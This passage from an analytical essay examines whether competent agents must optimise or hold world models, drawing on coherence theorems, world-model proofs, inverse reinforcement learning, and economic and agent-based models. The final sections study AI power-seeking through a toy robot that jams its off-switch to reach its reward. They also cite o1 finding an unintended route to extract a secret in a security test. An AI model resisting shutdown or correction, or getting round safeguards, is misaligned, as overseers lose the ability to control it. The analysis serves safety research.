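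Brooks built his robots in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places it could see. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one, but the robot had no central planner. Brooks held that such a robot's goals are implicit in its layers and that nothing inside it has to represent them.

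Another of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had grasped something. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore carry on as if it had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan might have needed a special instruction for this.

Herbert did well in cluttered rooms that nobody had mapped for it, so rules can work in more environments than the wall robot suggests. But its designers chose each reflex knowing what offices and cans are like. Richens and colleagues write that later agents trained without an explicit model have largely supported Brooks's view, because they handle a wide range of tasks. They add that there is growing evidence that some of these agents learn an implicit model anyway, and may even plan.

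### Copying an optimiser into a table

A large enough lookup table can reproduce anything an optimiser does, just as the wall robot's lookup table reproduces the moves of its map program. So competent behaviour doesn't logically require a search at the moment of acting.

The difficulty with the wall robot's lookup table is its size, which roughly doubles with every extra step, from 2,046 rows for ten steps to more than two billion for thirty. The map program stays the same length however long the robot runs. Someone also has to fill in the table, and the obvious way to do that well is to run an optimiser first, which makes the table a case of amortised optimisation. So the table is a good counterexample to the claim that competence logically requires search, but it gives little reason to expect highly competent machines without any optimisation in their history.

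### Going round in circles

According to a well-known argument, competence requires more than rules, because an agent that doesn't maximise a utility function will waste things it cares about. For example, a delivery robot might prefer waiting in the hall to waiting in the kitchen, the kitchen to the garage, and the garage to the hall, and be willing to use 1% of its battery to move to a room it prefers. If it starts in the hall, it drives to the garage, then to the kitchen, and then back to the hall. It is now where it started with 3% less charge, and the same preferences would lead it to repeat the loop.

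Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because a trader who controlled the doors could charge the robot for every move. No utility function over the three rooms fits the robot's preferences, because the hall would need a higher number than the kitchen, the kitchen a higher number than the garage, and the garage a higher number than the hall.

People often support the argument with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, and it has four assumptions:

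- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same lottery Z in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

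If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that, in Levine's statement of the theorem, the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

Here ω is an outcome and L(ω) is its probability under L, so each side is an average utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and scale.

The numbers come from the robot's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. Suppose it prefers cell 4 to cell 2 and cell 2 to cell 0. We can assign cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 0 a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between being in cell 2 for certain and having a 70% chance of cell 4 and a 30% chance of cell 0, the utility of cell 2 is 0.7.

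### What counts as an outcome

Shah accepts the theorem, but in his 2018 essay he argues that it gives no reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, because an agent with any policy maximises some utility function over histories. He adds that most of the axioms concern lotteries, so in a world without chance the theorem requires only that the agent's preferences form an ordering of histories, which can put any history first.

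The delivery robot's circular tour is a loss only if the room it ends up in and the charge it has left are all that matter. If the robot also cares about its route, then "in the hall after a tour of the house" is a different outcome from "in the hall without having moved", and it can prefer the tour without having cyclic preferences. AI Impacts imagines an airline announcing to its passengers that it has money-pumped them. A passenger who paid for a round trip ends up in the same place with less money, but isn't worried, because they wanted the trip.

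Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she argues that coherence arguments do imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

I think the best way to defend a pressure of this kind is to add a premise about where agents come from.

 

Levine offers two reasons to think that doing well may require optimisation. Competition may weed out agents that spend resources only to end up where they started, and reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. A company that rewards deliveries and counts the cost of electricity will soon replace a robot that tours the house, even if the tour scores highly on some utility function over histories.

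This answers Shah on behaviour, since he denies only that the theorem is enough by itself. But the pressure acts on results, so a trainer who scores only catches has no reason to replace the fielder's rule with a planner, because the rule already produces them.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a different objection. Thornley examined the theorems people often cite for the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy, and found that none of them establishes it. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

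Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, since they concern people who accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they restrict only degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley thinks completeness is the assumption an agent can most easily do without. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

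There is a money pump for such people too. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. They don't mind either swap, but they end up a dollar poorer. However, their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, once they have given up the egg, they refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He proves that, if their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices, the policy protects them from every such pump and never makes them act against a preference.

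A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of constructing coherence arguments. One other way is to suppose that the agent can't foresee the choices it will face. For example, someone might have a preferential gap between a theatre ticket and a meal out. On Monday they choose a ticket over a meal plus a dollar. On Tuesday they get an unexpected choice between a ticket and a meal, and take the meal. They now have one ticket and one meal. If they had made the opposite choice each day, they would also have a dollar.

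Thornley's policy prevents this loss if it covers both days, because someone who turned down a meal plus a dollar on Monday can't accept a plain meal on Tuesday. But Monday's arbitrary choice then settles how they rank tickets and meals from then on. After enough choices like this, they will act much like someone whose preferences were complete all along.

Thornley could fairly blame the lost dollar on the agent's ignorance of Tuesday's offer rather than on its preferences. But an agent that has to do well in many environments will often not know what comes next. If it still wastes nothing, it probably behaves as if it had fairly stable exchange rates between the things it cares about. This claim of as-if optimisation has some content, because it rules out certain combinations of choices. We still can't infer from it whether the agent calculates anything, and it doesn't apply to the wall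 robot, which never trades one thing for another.

### From behaviour to structure

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* is about the next step, inferring what is inside a system from what it does. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is an attempt to make that question precise enough to answer.

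Altair's working picture of agent structure has three parts. A world model learns about the environment from observations, a planning module finds possible actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values determines which result is best. "Agent-like behaviour" means steering the environment towards some target, so the question is roughly whether anything whose behaviour optimises well enough must also contain an optimiser.

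The answer depends on the environments, because a system doesn't need to optimise if one simple rule works in all of them. If they are all mazes without loops, and all that matters is reaching the end, a robot that keeps to the left-hand wall always succeeds without planning. Similarly, the wall robot's two-row table works in a straight corridor of any length.

The left-hand rule can fail in mazes with loops, because the robot may circle an isolated block of walls for ever. In the nineteenth century, Trémaux described a longer rule that handles these mazes too. The walker marks each passage on the way through and never enters one that already has two marks. The walker doesn't compare outcomes, but the marks gradually form a map on the floor. As environments get harder, it becomes less clear whether to call a successful method a rule or a model with a procedure for using it.

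Altair excludes lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. With a limit of a million rows, a table for the robot with one on–off sensor can't cover more than 18 steps. Any policy that does well for longer must have a description shorter than its table, and whatever makes the shorter description possible is a kind of structure. The limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program does well everywhere. Altair therefore sets the limit no lower than the length of a policy that has agent structure.

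One would then run the policies for longer, demand better performance and tighten the limit, and check whether the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure. Altair also suggests ruling out tables by requiring robustness, since any finite table will lack rows it needs in some larger set of environments.

Limits on length don't exclude short rules such as the left-hand rule, which is shorter than almost any planner. Only harder environments can rule it out. Altair doesn't claim a theorem, or even a conjecture, because most of the terms are still undefined. He would find it equally exciting if someone proved that a policy could do robustly well with no agent structure. Dovetail thinks such a result could also help people build capable systems that are less dangerous.

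### Agents that fail

Dovetail's use of "agent" seems to contradict Flint's. Its page *Agent* lists five parts of an agent: a boundary, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning, that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The first two make up the agent frame, which Flint says doesn't presuppose the other three.

*Agent* argues informally that a system needs a world model to do well in many environments. A series of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another. A system that succeeds in both must therefore use its observations to work out which one it is in, which requires some kind of model.

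The argument shows that the system's actions must depend on its observations, but it is less convincing about whether the system needs a model. The wall robot has to go forward four times in a five-cell corridor and eight times in a nine-cell one. It gets both right by reading its bump sensor, without working out how long the corridor is. One could call the sensor reading a model, but by that standard a thermostat also has a model.

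According to *Defining agents*, successful agents are optimisers, so one could start looking for agents by looking for optimisation. *Unsuccessful agents* allows for agents that don't optimise, such as a utility-maximising program in an environment where it can't achieve anything. The program might have no inputs or outputs, be unable to observe what matters for its values, or have models too crude for its surroundings. An adversary might also work out what it wants and do the opposite.

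The wall robot with a map is still an agent when its wheels spin on a wet floor, though an unsuccessful one. Dovetail treats such cases as exceptions to a robust generalisation that agents are a type of optimiser.

The disagreement with Flint is therefore partly about the meaning of "agent". Flint would call the robot with one logic gate an agent, while Dovetail wouldn't. But even as Dovetail uses the word, calling something an agent only describes its structure, and you would also need to know about its environment before concluding that it steers anything.

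### What robust decisions reveal

Some arguments from competence include proofs that use *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of that of the best possible policy.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved one such result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). In Levine's account, an agent makes a decision and receives a known utility that depends on the decision and on parts of the world that the decision doesn't change. An experimenter alters the world in many ways, for example by fixing a variable or hiding an observation, and tells the agent what has changed. The regret condition requires the agent's expected utility to be within δ of the best possible after every such change.

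For almost all problems of this kind, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The error shrinks to zero as δ does. If δ is zero, the decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities exactly.

The proof looks for points where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments for a disease with two types. Treatment A cures 80% of patients with type 1 and nobody else, and treatment B cures 40% of patients with type 2 and nobody else. An experimenter varies α, the proportion of patients with type 1. An optimal doctor switches treatments when

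0.8α = 0.4(1 − α)

which is when α is 1/3. Someone who knows only that the doctor wants to cure patients, and sees the switch at 1/3, can infer that A is twice as effective against its type as B is against its own. Other experiments give more equations, until there are enough to recover the whole model.

### What reaching many goals reveals

The treatment problem involves a single decision. Richens and colleagues extended the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the history and a goal as inputs.

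A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The regret condition is that, for every goal up to depth n,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability that any policy could achieve

If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

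√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.05 with goals of depth 201. At the same depth, the error could be up to 0.16 for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Reducing that limit to 0.05 requires goals of depth 2,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model in its policy, provided it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

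The method extracts the model by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a wall robot that can also reverse and accept goals might be on a wet floor, where "forward" takes it from cell 1 to cell 2 only 70% of the time. Someone asks it to make ten attempts, going back to cell 1 after each success, and gives it two ways to meet the goal. It can start with "stay", in which case at most k attempts must succeed, or with "forward", in which case more than k must succeed.

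With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the robot should begin with "forward". With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it should begin with "stay". An observer who sees the robot's choice change between k = 6 and k = 7 can infer that about seven attempts in ten succeed, without looking at the floor. More attempts give a more precise estimate.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy of an optimal agent that only needs to choose well for the next step. If the robot only has to maximise its chance of being in cell 2 at the next step, it should choose "forward" whether this works 70% or 99% of the time, so its policy doesn't show which probability is correct.

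Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and can see the whole state. An agent that chooses at random must still learn about its environment, although the estimates are worse and the proof for random policies requires δ to be below one half. He also shows that competence at goals with only two alternatives is enough, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of a given depth.

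*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every task with low regret on average. Nayebi also reduces prediction to bets, and proves that an agent that can't see everything needs a memory that works like a belief about what it can't see. The agent must distinguish any two histories that call for different bets. The latching robot's stored bit is a very small example of such a memory, because it records whether the robot has touched the wall.

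### Why a world model isn't yet optimisation

These theorems show that a policy contains enough information for an outsider who can query it to reconstruct a model. Levine points out that the 2024 theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does. Suppose someone stored the goal-taking robot's choices in a table, with a row for every combination of goal and history. The table would make the same choice as the robot on every bet, so an observer could extract the same 70% from it. It would contain a world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem without predicting or comparing anything when it acts.

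An explicit model of the environment isn't enough for optimisation. A weather forecasting program has a detailed model of the atmosphere but doesn't use it to choose actions that change the weather. To optimise in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, it would also need a criterion for ranking outcomes and a search that uses the model to find actions leading to highly ranked ones.

Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older methods. Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to try to infer the goal. Their own method uses a policy and a goal to recover the model. Because the theorem assumes a goal, it can't be used to prove that a competent agent must have one.

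An agent that meets the regret condition will also bring about whichever of a huge number of goals someone gives it, nearly as reliably as possible. If an optimiser is anything that reliably steers its surroundings towards a target, the proof already assumes that the agent is one. But the proof doesn't show whether the agent is an optimiser if being one requires search.

### The narrow agent and the general one

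The wall robot falls outside the 2025 theorem because it doesn't accept goals, can't see which cell it is in, and can never get from cell 4 back to cell 0. Suppose we add a reverse action and let the robot see its cell, but it still follows its old rule whatever goal we give it. It always achieves "reach cell 4" but never achieves "reach cell 4 and then cell 0", although another policy could do so with certainty. The only δ that covers both goals is therefore 1, which makes the denominator of the error formula zero, so the theorem puts no limit on the error. The same applies to a machine that only catches balls, even if it is extremely good at catching, because the theorem is about doing well at many tasks.

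The theorems imply that if a general agent can achieve deep goals in an environment, its policy must reflect how that environment works, whether or not its designers gave it a model. Brooks could still be right that the agent needs no central representation, since the information might be spread over many separate reflexes.

Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical machine could store a separate answer for each deep goal. A machine that handles such goals has to work out many of its answers from something more compact. It could do this by searching a model or by applying a general function that it learned in training. Nobody has yet proved that such a function must fail, or that one which succeeds widely enough must contain a search.

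## What goes wrong when behaviour is modelled with the wrong assumption?

Someone who wants to predict, help or control a machine has to assume something about how it chooses its actions. They may mistake a machine that follows a fixed rule for one that optimises a goal, or the reverse. Either mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, because both assumptions may fit everything the machine has done so far.

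### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, and infers a reward function from it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) relate it to the economists' idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they want. They point out that it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is really the expert's if an engineer only wants a machine to copy the expert's skill, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what someone wants.

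Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for the one that makes the observed action better than the next best by the widest margin. They also subtract a penalty for the size of the rewards, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this favours functions with rewards in only a few states.

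For the wall robot, let the rewards for the five cells, r₀ to r₄, lie between −1 and 1, and keep the discount factor of 0.9. In cells 0 to 3, the margin between "forward" and "stay" is 0.9 times the difference between the next cell's value and the current cell's. In cell 4 both actions leave the robot where it is, so the margin is 0. When we add up the margins, every value cancels except the first and the last:

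total margin = 0.9 × (value of cell 4 − value of cell 0)

≈ 3.10r₄ − 0.90r₀ − 0.81r₁ − 0.73r₂ − 0.66r₃

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each unit of reward, positive or negative. A reward of 1 in cell 4 adds 3.10, which is more than the penalty, so it is worth including. A reward of −1 in any other cell adds at most 0.90, which is less than the penalty, so it is left out. The resulting reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else.

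The observer would conclude that the robot wants to be in cell 4. This is close to the truth for the version with a map, which gives higher-numbered cells higher scores. In the version with one logic gate, nothing in the machine corresponds to the inferred reward, which leads to a wrong prediction once someone adds a barrier and a side passage. The observer can't detect this problem from the calculation, because it only compares reward functions with one another and never with a plain rule.

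Wrongly assuming that a person's behaviour optimises a goal can harm them. Suppose someone has paid for a gym membership for years only because the payment is automatic. A helper that treats each payment as a well-informed choice will conclude that they value the gym, and may renew the membership when it expires.

### Separating what someone wants from how they choose

A better helper would allow for the fact that people often choose badly. It would then have to infer both what the person wants and how they get from wanting to acting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a *planner*. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases. The helper sees only the policy π and has to find a pair for which

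p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π. This is because one can always choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

They describe three simple pairs that always fit, which they call degenerate. For the wall robot these are:

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
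|---|---|
| nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | it follows its two-row table regardless |
| to do what its table says, with 1 for each action in the table and 0 for any other | it takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid what its table says, with −1 for each action in the table and 0 for any other | it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three descriptions imply the same move after every sensor reading, so watching the robot in more corridors wouldn't help to choose between them.

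Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair is enough to work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

We can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites by preferring simpler explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the new pair takes only slightly longer to describe. For example, a person who likes chocolate and chooses sensibly will buy the same things as a person who hates chocolate and always chooses what they want least.

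A believable account of a person is probably much longer than these, because it has to record their biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to give its strength for each. This part of their argument is informal, and the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. They conclude that people who judge one another's motives must share assumptions about what counts as a desire or a mistake, and that a machine can't learn these assumptions from observation alone.

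Armstrong and Mindermann call the first pair degenerate because they start from human beings, who have preferences. The same pair correctly describes the wall robot with one logic gate, since the robot would follow its table whatever rewards anyone attached to the cells. It doesn't correctly describe a version with a map and a sensor for the cell number, which drives somewhere else if an engineer changes the scores. An engineer can discover this difference by opening the two machines, but an observer in the corridor can't.

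### A model of the chooser that is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers pick a planner in advance. According to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods use one of three. *Optimality* means that the subject always takes a best action. *Boltzmann rationality* means that better actions are more likely, according to

P(action a in state s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

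Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the subject can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, and β determines how strongly the subject favours better actions. In the third model, *maximal causal entropy*, the subject balances reward against keeping its choices random.

Even with a model that allows for mistakes, an observer can infer preferences that aren't there. If the wall robot's only reward is for being in cell 4, then once it is there, staying still and pushing against the wall are equally good, and a Boltzmann-rational robot would choose each half the time. The real robot stays still every time. An observer who uses this model will conclude that the robot dislikes pushing against the wall, and the longer they watch, the stronger the dislike will seem. If the engineer had left the motor running instead, the observer would have inferred that the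 robot likes pushing.

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes about how a subject chooses still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer the right reward. An observer who assumes the subject is optimal can't be wrong about that at all. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error. If the observer only needs a reward with the same best policies as the true one, the assumption works for any subject that takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. If the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies, only β can be wrong. These theorems assume that the subject has a true reward, so they give no reason to trust a reward inferred from watching a logic gate.

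None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. In 2022, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the error in the reward can exceed any bound below 0.5. They describe two rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated.

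The corridor shows how this can happen. Take the reward of 1 for each step in cell 4 and add three payments: +900 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, −100 for each step spent waiting in cell 2, and −1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting in cell 2 for ever costs

100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

This equals the loss from leaving, so the reward in cell 4 makes driving on the better choice. Moving into cell 2 gains the robot 900 now and loses it 1,000 one step later, which is equivalent to losing 900 now, so the gain and loss cancel here too. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell this strange reward from the plain one by watching the robot.

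If the true discount factor is 0.89, waiting in cell 2 for ever carries a total penalty of only 100 / 0.11, or about 909, while leaving still carries a penalty of 1,000. The later reward in cell 4 is worth about 7, too little to make up the difference. A helper that had inferred the strange reward and then used the true factor would therefore hold the robot in cell 2, although the robot had always driven straight through it. If the assumed and true factors differed by less than 0.01, larger rewards and penalties would produce the same result.

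A sensible observer who preferred small and simple rewards wouldn't choose such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that the usual error is large. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of the chooser led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

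### Shoppers who choose at random

A population's orderly behaviour can also make it seem that its members are optimising when they are not. People buy less of something when its price rises. Economists usually explain this by assuming that each shopper makes the best use of their money, but in 1962 Gary Becker showed that shoppers who choose on impulse would produce the same pattern.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof for two goods. A shopper has income I and spends a random share α of it on the first good, whose price is p. They therefore buy αI/p of it. If the average share is ᾱ, the average purchase is

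x̄ = ᾱI / p

This falls when p rises. Becker assumed that every division of the money was equally likely, but Peck shows that the result holds for any distribution of shares whose average is neither 0 nor 1.

For example, suppose shoppers with £60 each divide it at random between apples and bread, spending half on apples on average. They buy an average of 30 apples each when apples cost £1, and 15 when apples cost £2. The budget alone explains the drop, because a random division of the same £60 buys fewer apples when they cost more.

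These averages also match the purchases of a single shopper who maximises the square root of apples × loaves, because that shopper would always spend half their money on apples and half on loaves. The averages would therefore pass Afriat's test, even though an individual's random purchases might fail it. An economist with only the averages could fit this utility function perfectly, although it described none of the actual shoppers.

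Seeing the difference would require changing something other than the budget. If a rumour spread that the apples were full of worms, shoppers who cared about what they ate would buy fewer, while the random shoppers would go on as before. More generally, according to Econlib, Becker's argument works only for changes that directly affect which choices people can afford.

The economist Israel Kirzner raised another objection. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009), he replied that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker's shoppers take prices as given. According to Econlib, Kirzner held that not everyone in a market in equilibrium can simply accept prices, so at least some people must be acting purposefully.

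### Markets without clever traders

Thirty years later, in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that submitted random bids and offers, so the prices also came from random behaviour. The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The programs didn't learn or look for profit. In one version, they could not buy goods for more than the goods were worth to them or sell goods for less than the goods cost them.

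Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gains as a share of the most they could have gained. The constraint alone raised it close to 100%. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motives or intelligence.

A small market shows why the constraint helps so much. Suppose the goods are worth £10, £8 and £3 to three buyers, and cost three sellers £2, £4 and £9. The best outcome is for the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of £12. Without the constraint, the third buyer might buy from the third seller, for a total loss of £6. With it, the buyer never bids more than £3 and the seller never asks for less than £9, so they can't trade. The first buyer could still buy from the third seller, for a total gain of just £1, but would have to bid at least £9, when their bids can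 fall anywhere between nothing and £10. More often, a cheaper seller's offer will come first.

Each trader knows what the goods are worth to it and refuses to trade at a loss. This is a fixed rule, not a search for the best deal, but it contains some of what we would call rationality. The market's efficiency also depended on a feature of Gode and Sunder's auction, in which each trade cancelled all the remaining bids and offers, so the traders drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature, and refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning also becomes much more valuable, whereas with fresh draws it slightly reduces efficiency. The repeated draws seem to partly substitute for cleverer traders.

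### Models that start from rules

Researchers who build *agent-based models* have long used the word "agent" for something that follows a rule. They give each simulated agent a simple rule, let the agents interact, and watch what the population does. Gode and Sunder's market is now a classroom example of this method. *Zero-Intelligence Trading in Markets*, on SERC's teaching materials website, has students run the market in NetLogo, a program for building such simulations.

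The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. Two groups of people live on a grid like a chessboard with some empty squares. Each person moves if fewer than a certain share of their neighbours, perhaps a third, belong to their own group. Although everyone would be content to live as a local minority, the board usually ends up divided into large blocks where most people's neighbours belong to their own group.

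Someone who saw only the model's final map and assumed that each person had chosen the neighbourhood they liked best would infer that people strongly prefer to live among their own group. The rule contains at most a mild preference, since people move when too few neighbours are like them but never compare squares to find the best one. A city that wanted to reduce segregation would need to know which account was right, because people who would accept a mixed neighbourhood might stay in one if somebody helped to create it.

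### Mistaking an optimiser for a fixed rule

The opposite mistake is to record how people behave under present conditions and assume they will behave the same way when conditions change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* that governments were making this mistake. They used past statistical relationships to predict the effects of new policies, but those relationships depended on decisions people had made under the old policies.

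One of his examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose prices have risen by about 2% a year for so long that workers expect this and settle for wage rises of 2%. In an unusual year, prices rise by 4%. Wages buy less, workers are cheaper for firms to employ, and unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. After several such years, a government might decide to keep inflation at 4%, hoping to keep unemployment at 4%.

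This works only until workers expect 4% inflation. They then ask for wage rises of 4%, firms no longer gain from hiring more of them, and unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays higher. The government had treated "settle for 2%" as a fixed rule, when the workers were trying to protect what their wages would buy.

The government's policy can fail even if the workers aren't very good optimisers. If they simply asked for a raise that matched last year's inflation, the result would be much the same after a year. In the agent frame, the workers' own policy is a function of the whole history, and it might never have changed. The government had only seen what the workers did after histories with low inflation. Announcing the change in advance would distinguish this rule from foresight, since workers who looked ahead and believed the announcement would ask for more at once.

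The wall robot that corrects its own map could mislead an observer in the same way. Its behaviour in an ordinary run fits the two-row table, but it still reaches the wall after someone swaps its commands. An engineer who swapped them to keep it away from the wall would be relying on the wrong model.

### Which argument about AI needs an optimiser?

The choice between the two models matters most in arguments that advanced AI systems will try to gain power or resist correction. In a well-known version, the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what they could do with power over people. He also warns that confusion about abstractions such as agency is one of the most likely ways for an argument like his to mislead.

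The argument has roughly three premises. The first, the only one that requires optimisation, is that the system compares possible futures and acts to bring about those that rank high by some criterion. The second is that it will usually get more of what ranks high if it has more resources, if nobody switches it off and if nobody changes the criterion. The third is that it understands this and can act on it.

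To test what each premise contributes, suppose a person waits beside cell 2 and switches the wall robot off when it arrives. The robot has an extra action, "jam", which takes one step and disables the switch. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| Robot | What it does from cell 0 |
|---|---|
| logic gate | drives to cell 2, where the person switches it off |
| map without the switch, reward for being in cell 4 | drives to cell 2, where the person switches it off |
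| map with the switch, reward for being in cell 4 | jams the switch and drives to cell 4 |
| map with the switch, penalty for using the battery | stays in cell 0 and leaves the switch alone |

The third robot calculates that driving ahead earns nothing, because it would never reach cell 4, while jamming the switch first earns 0.9⁵ × 10, or 5.90. This calculation requires no fear of being switched off and no survival instinct. If the person planned to change the robot's scores instead of switching it off, so that it would stop in cell 2 from then on, the robot would make the same calculation with its present scores and jam the switch.

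All four robots are agents in Flint's sense, but only one resists. Calling a system an agent means only that it takes in observations and outputs actions, so none of the three premises follows. Some utility function always fits the robot with the gate, but that doesn't help, because the function ranks the robot's usual moves highest, including the ones that lead to the switch.

The fourth robot satisfies the first premise but not the second. Being switched off uses no battery, so the robot has nothing to gain by resisting. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited predictive value, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more informative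 when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

A system that does no search may still resist being switched off. Suppose an engineer trains a robot in corridors where people often wait beside cell 2, and the robot can see them. A table with the row "if there is a person ahead and the switch still works, jam it" scores 5.90, and a table without that row scores 0, so training favours the first. The trained robot would resist by following that rule, but only in situations resembling its training, and someone could stop it with an unfamiliar switch. An optimiser with an accurate model of the new switch would search for a way round it too.

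### Does training supply the missing premise?

People who worry about AI usually reply that the first premise doesn't have to come from the word "agent". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will produce one that behaves as if it wants things, because behaving that way is an effective way to succeed. One of their examples is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret file, but the server had mistakenly not been started. o1 found another opening in the test system, started the server and made it output the secret.

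Someone who asks a machine to book a flight wants it to try a second airline if the first is full, and a company will pay more for a machine that can do this without instructions for every case. The same flexibility might help the machine get round a safeguard that blocks the booking.

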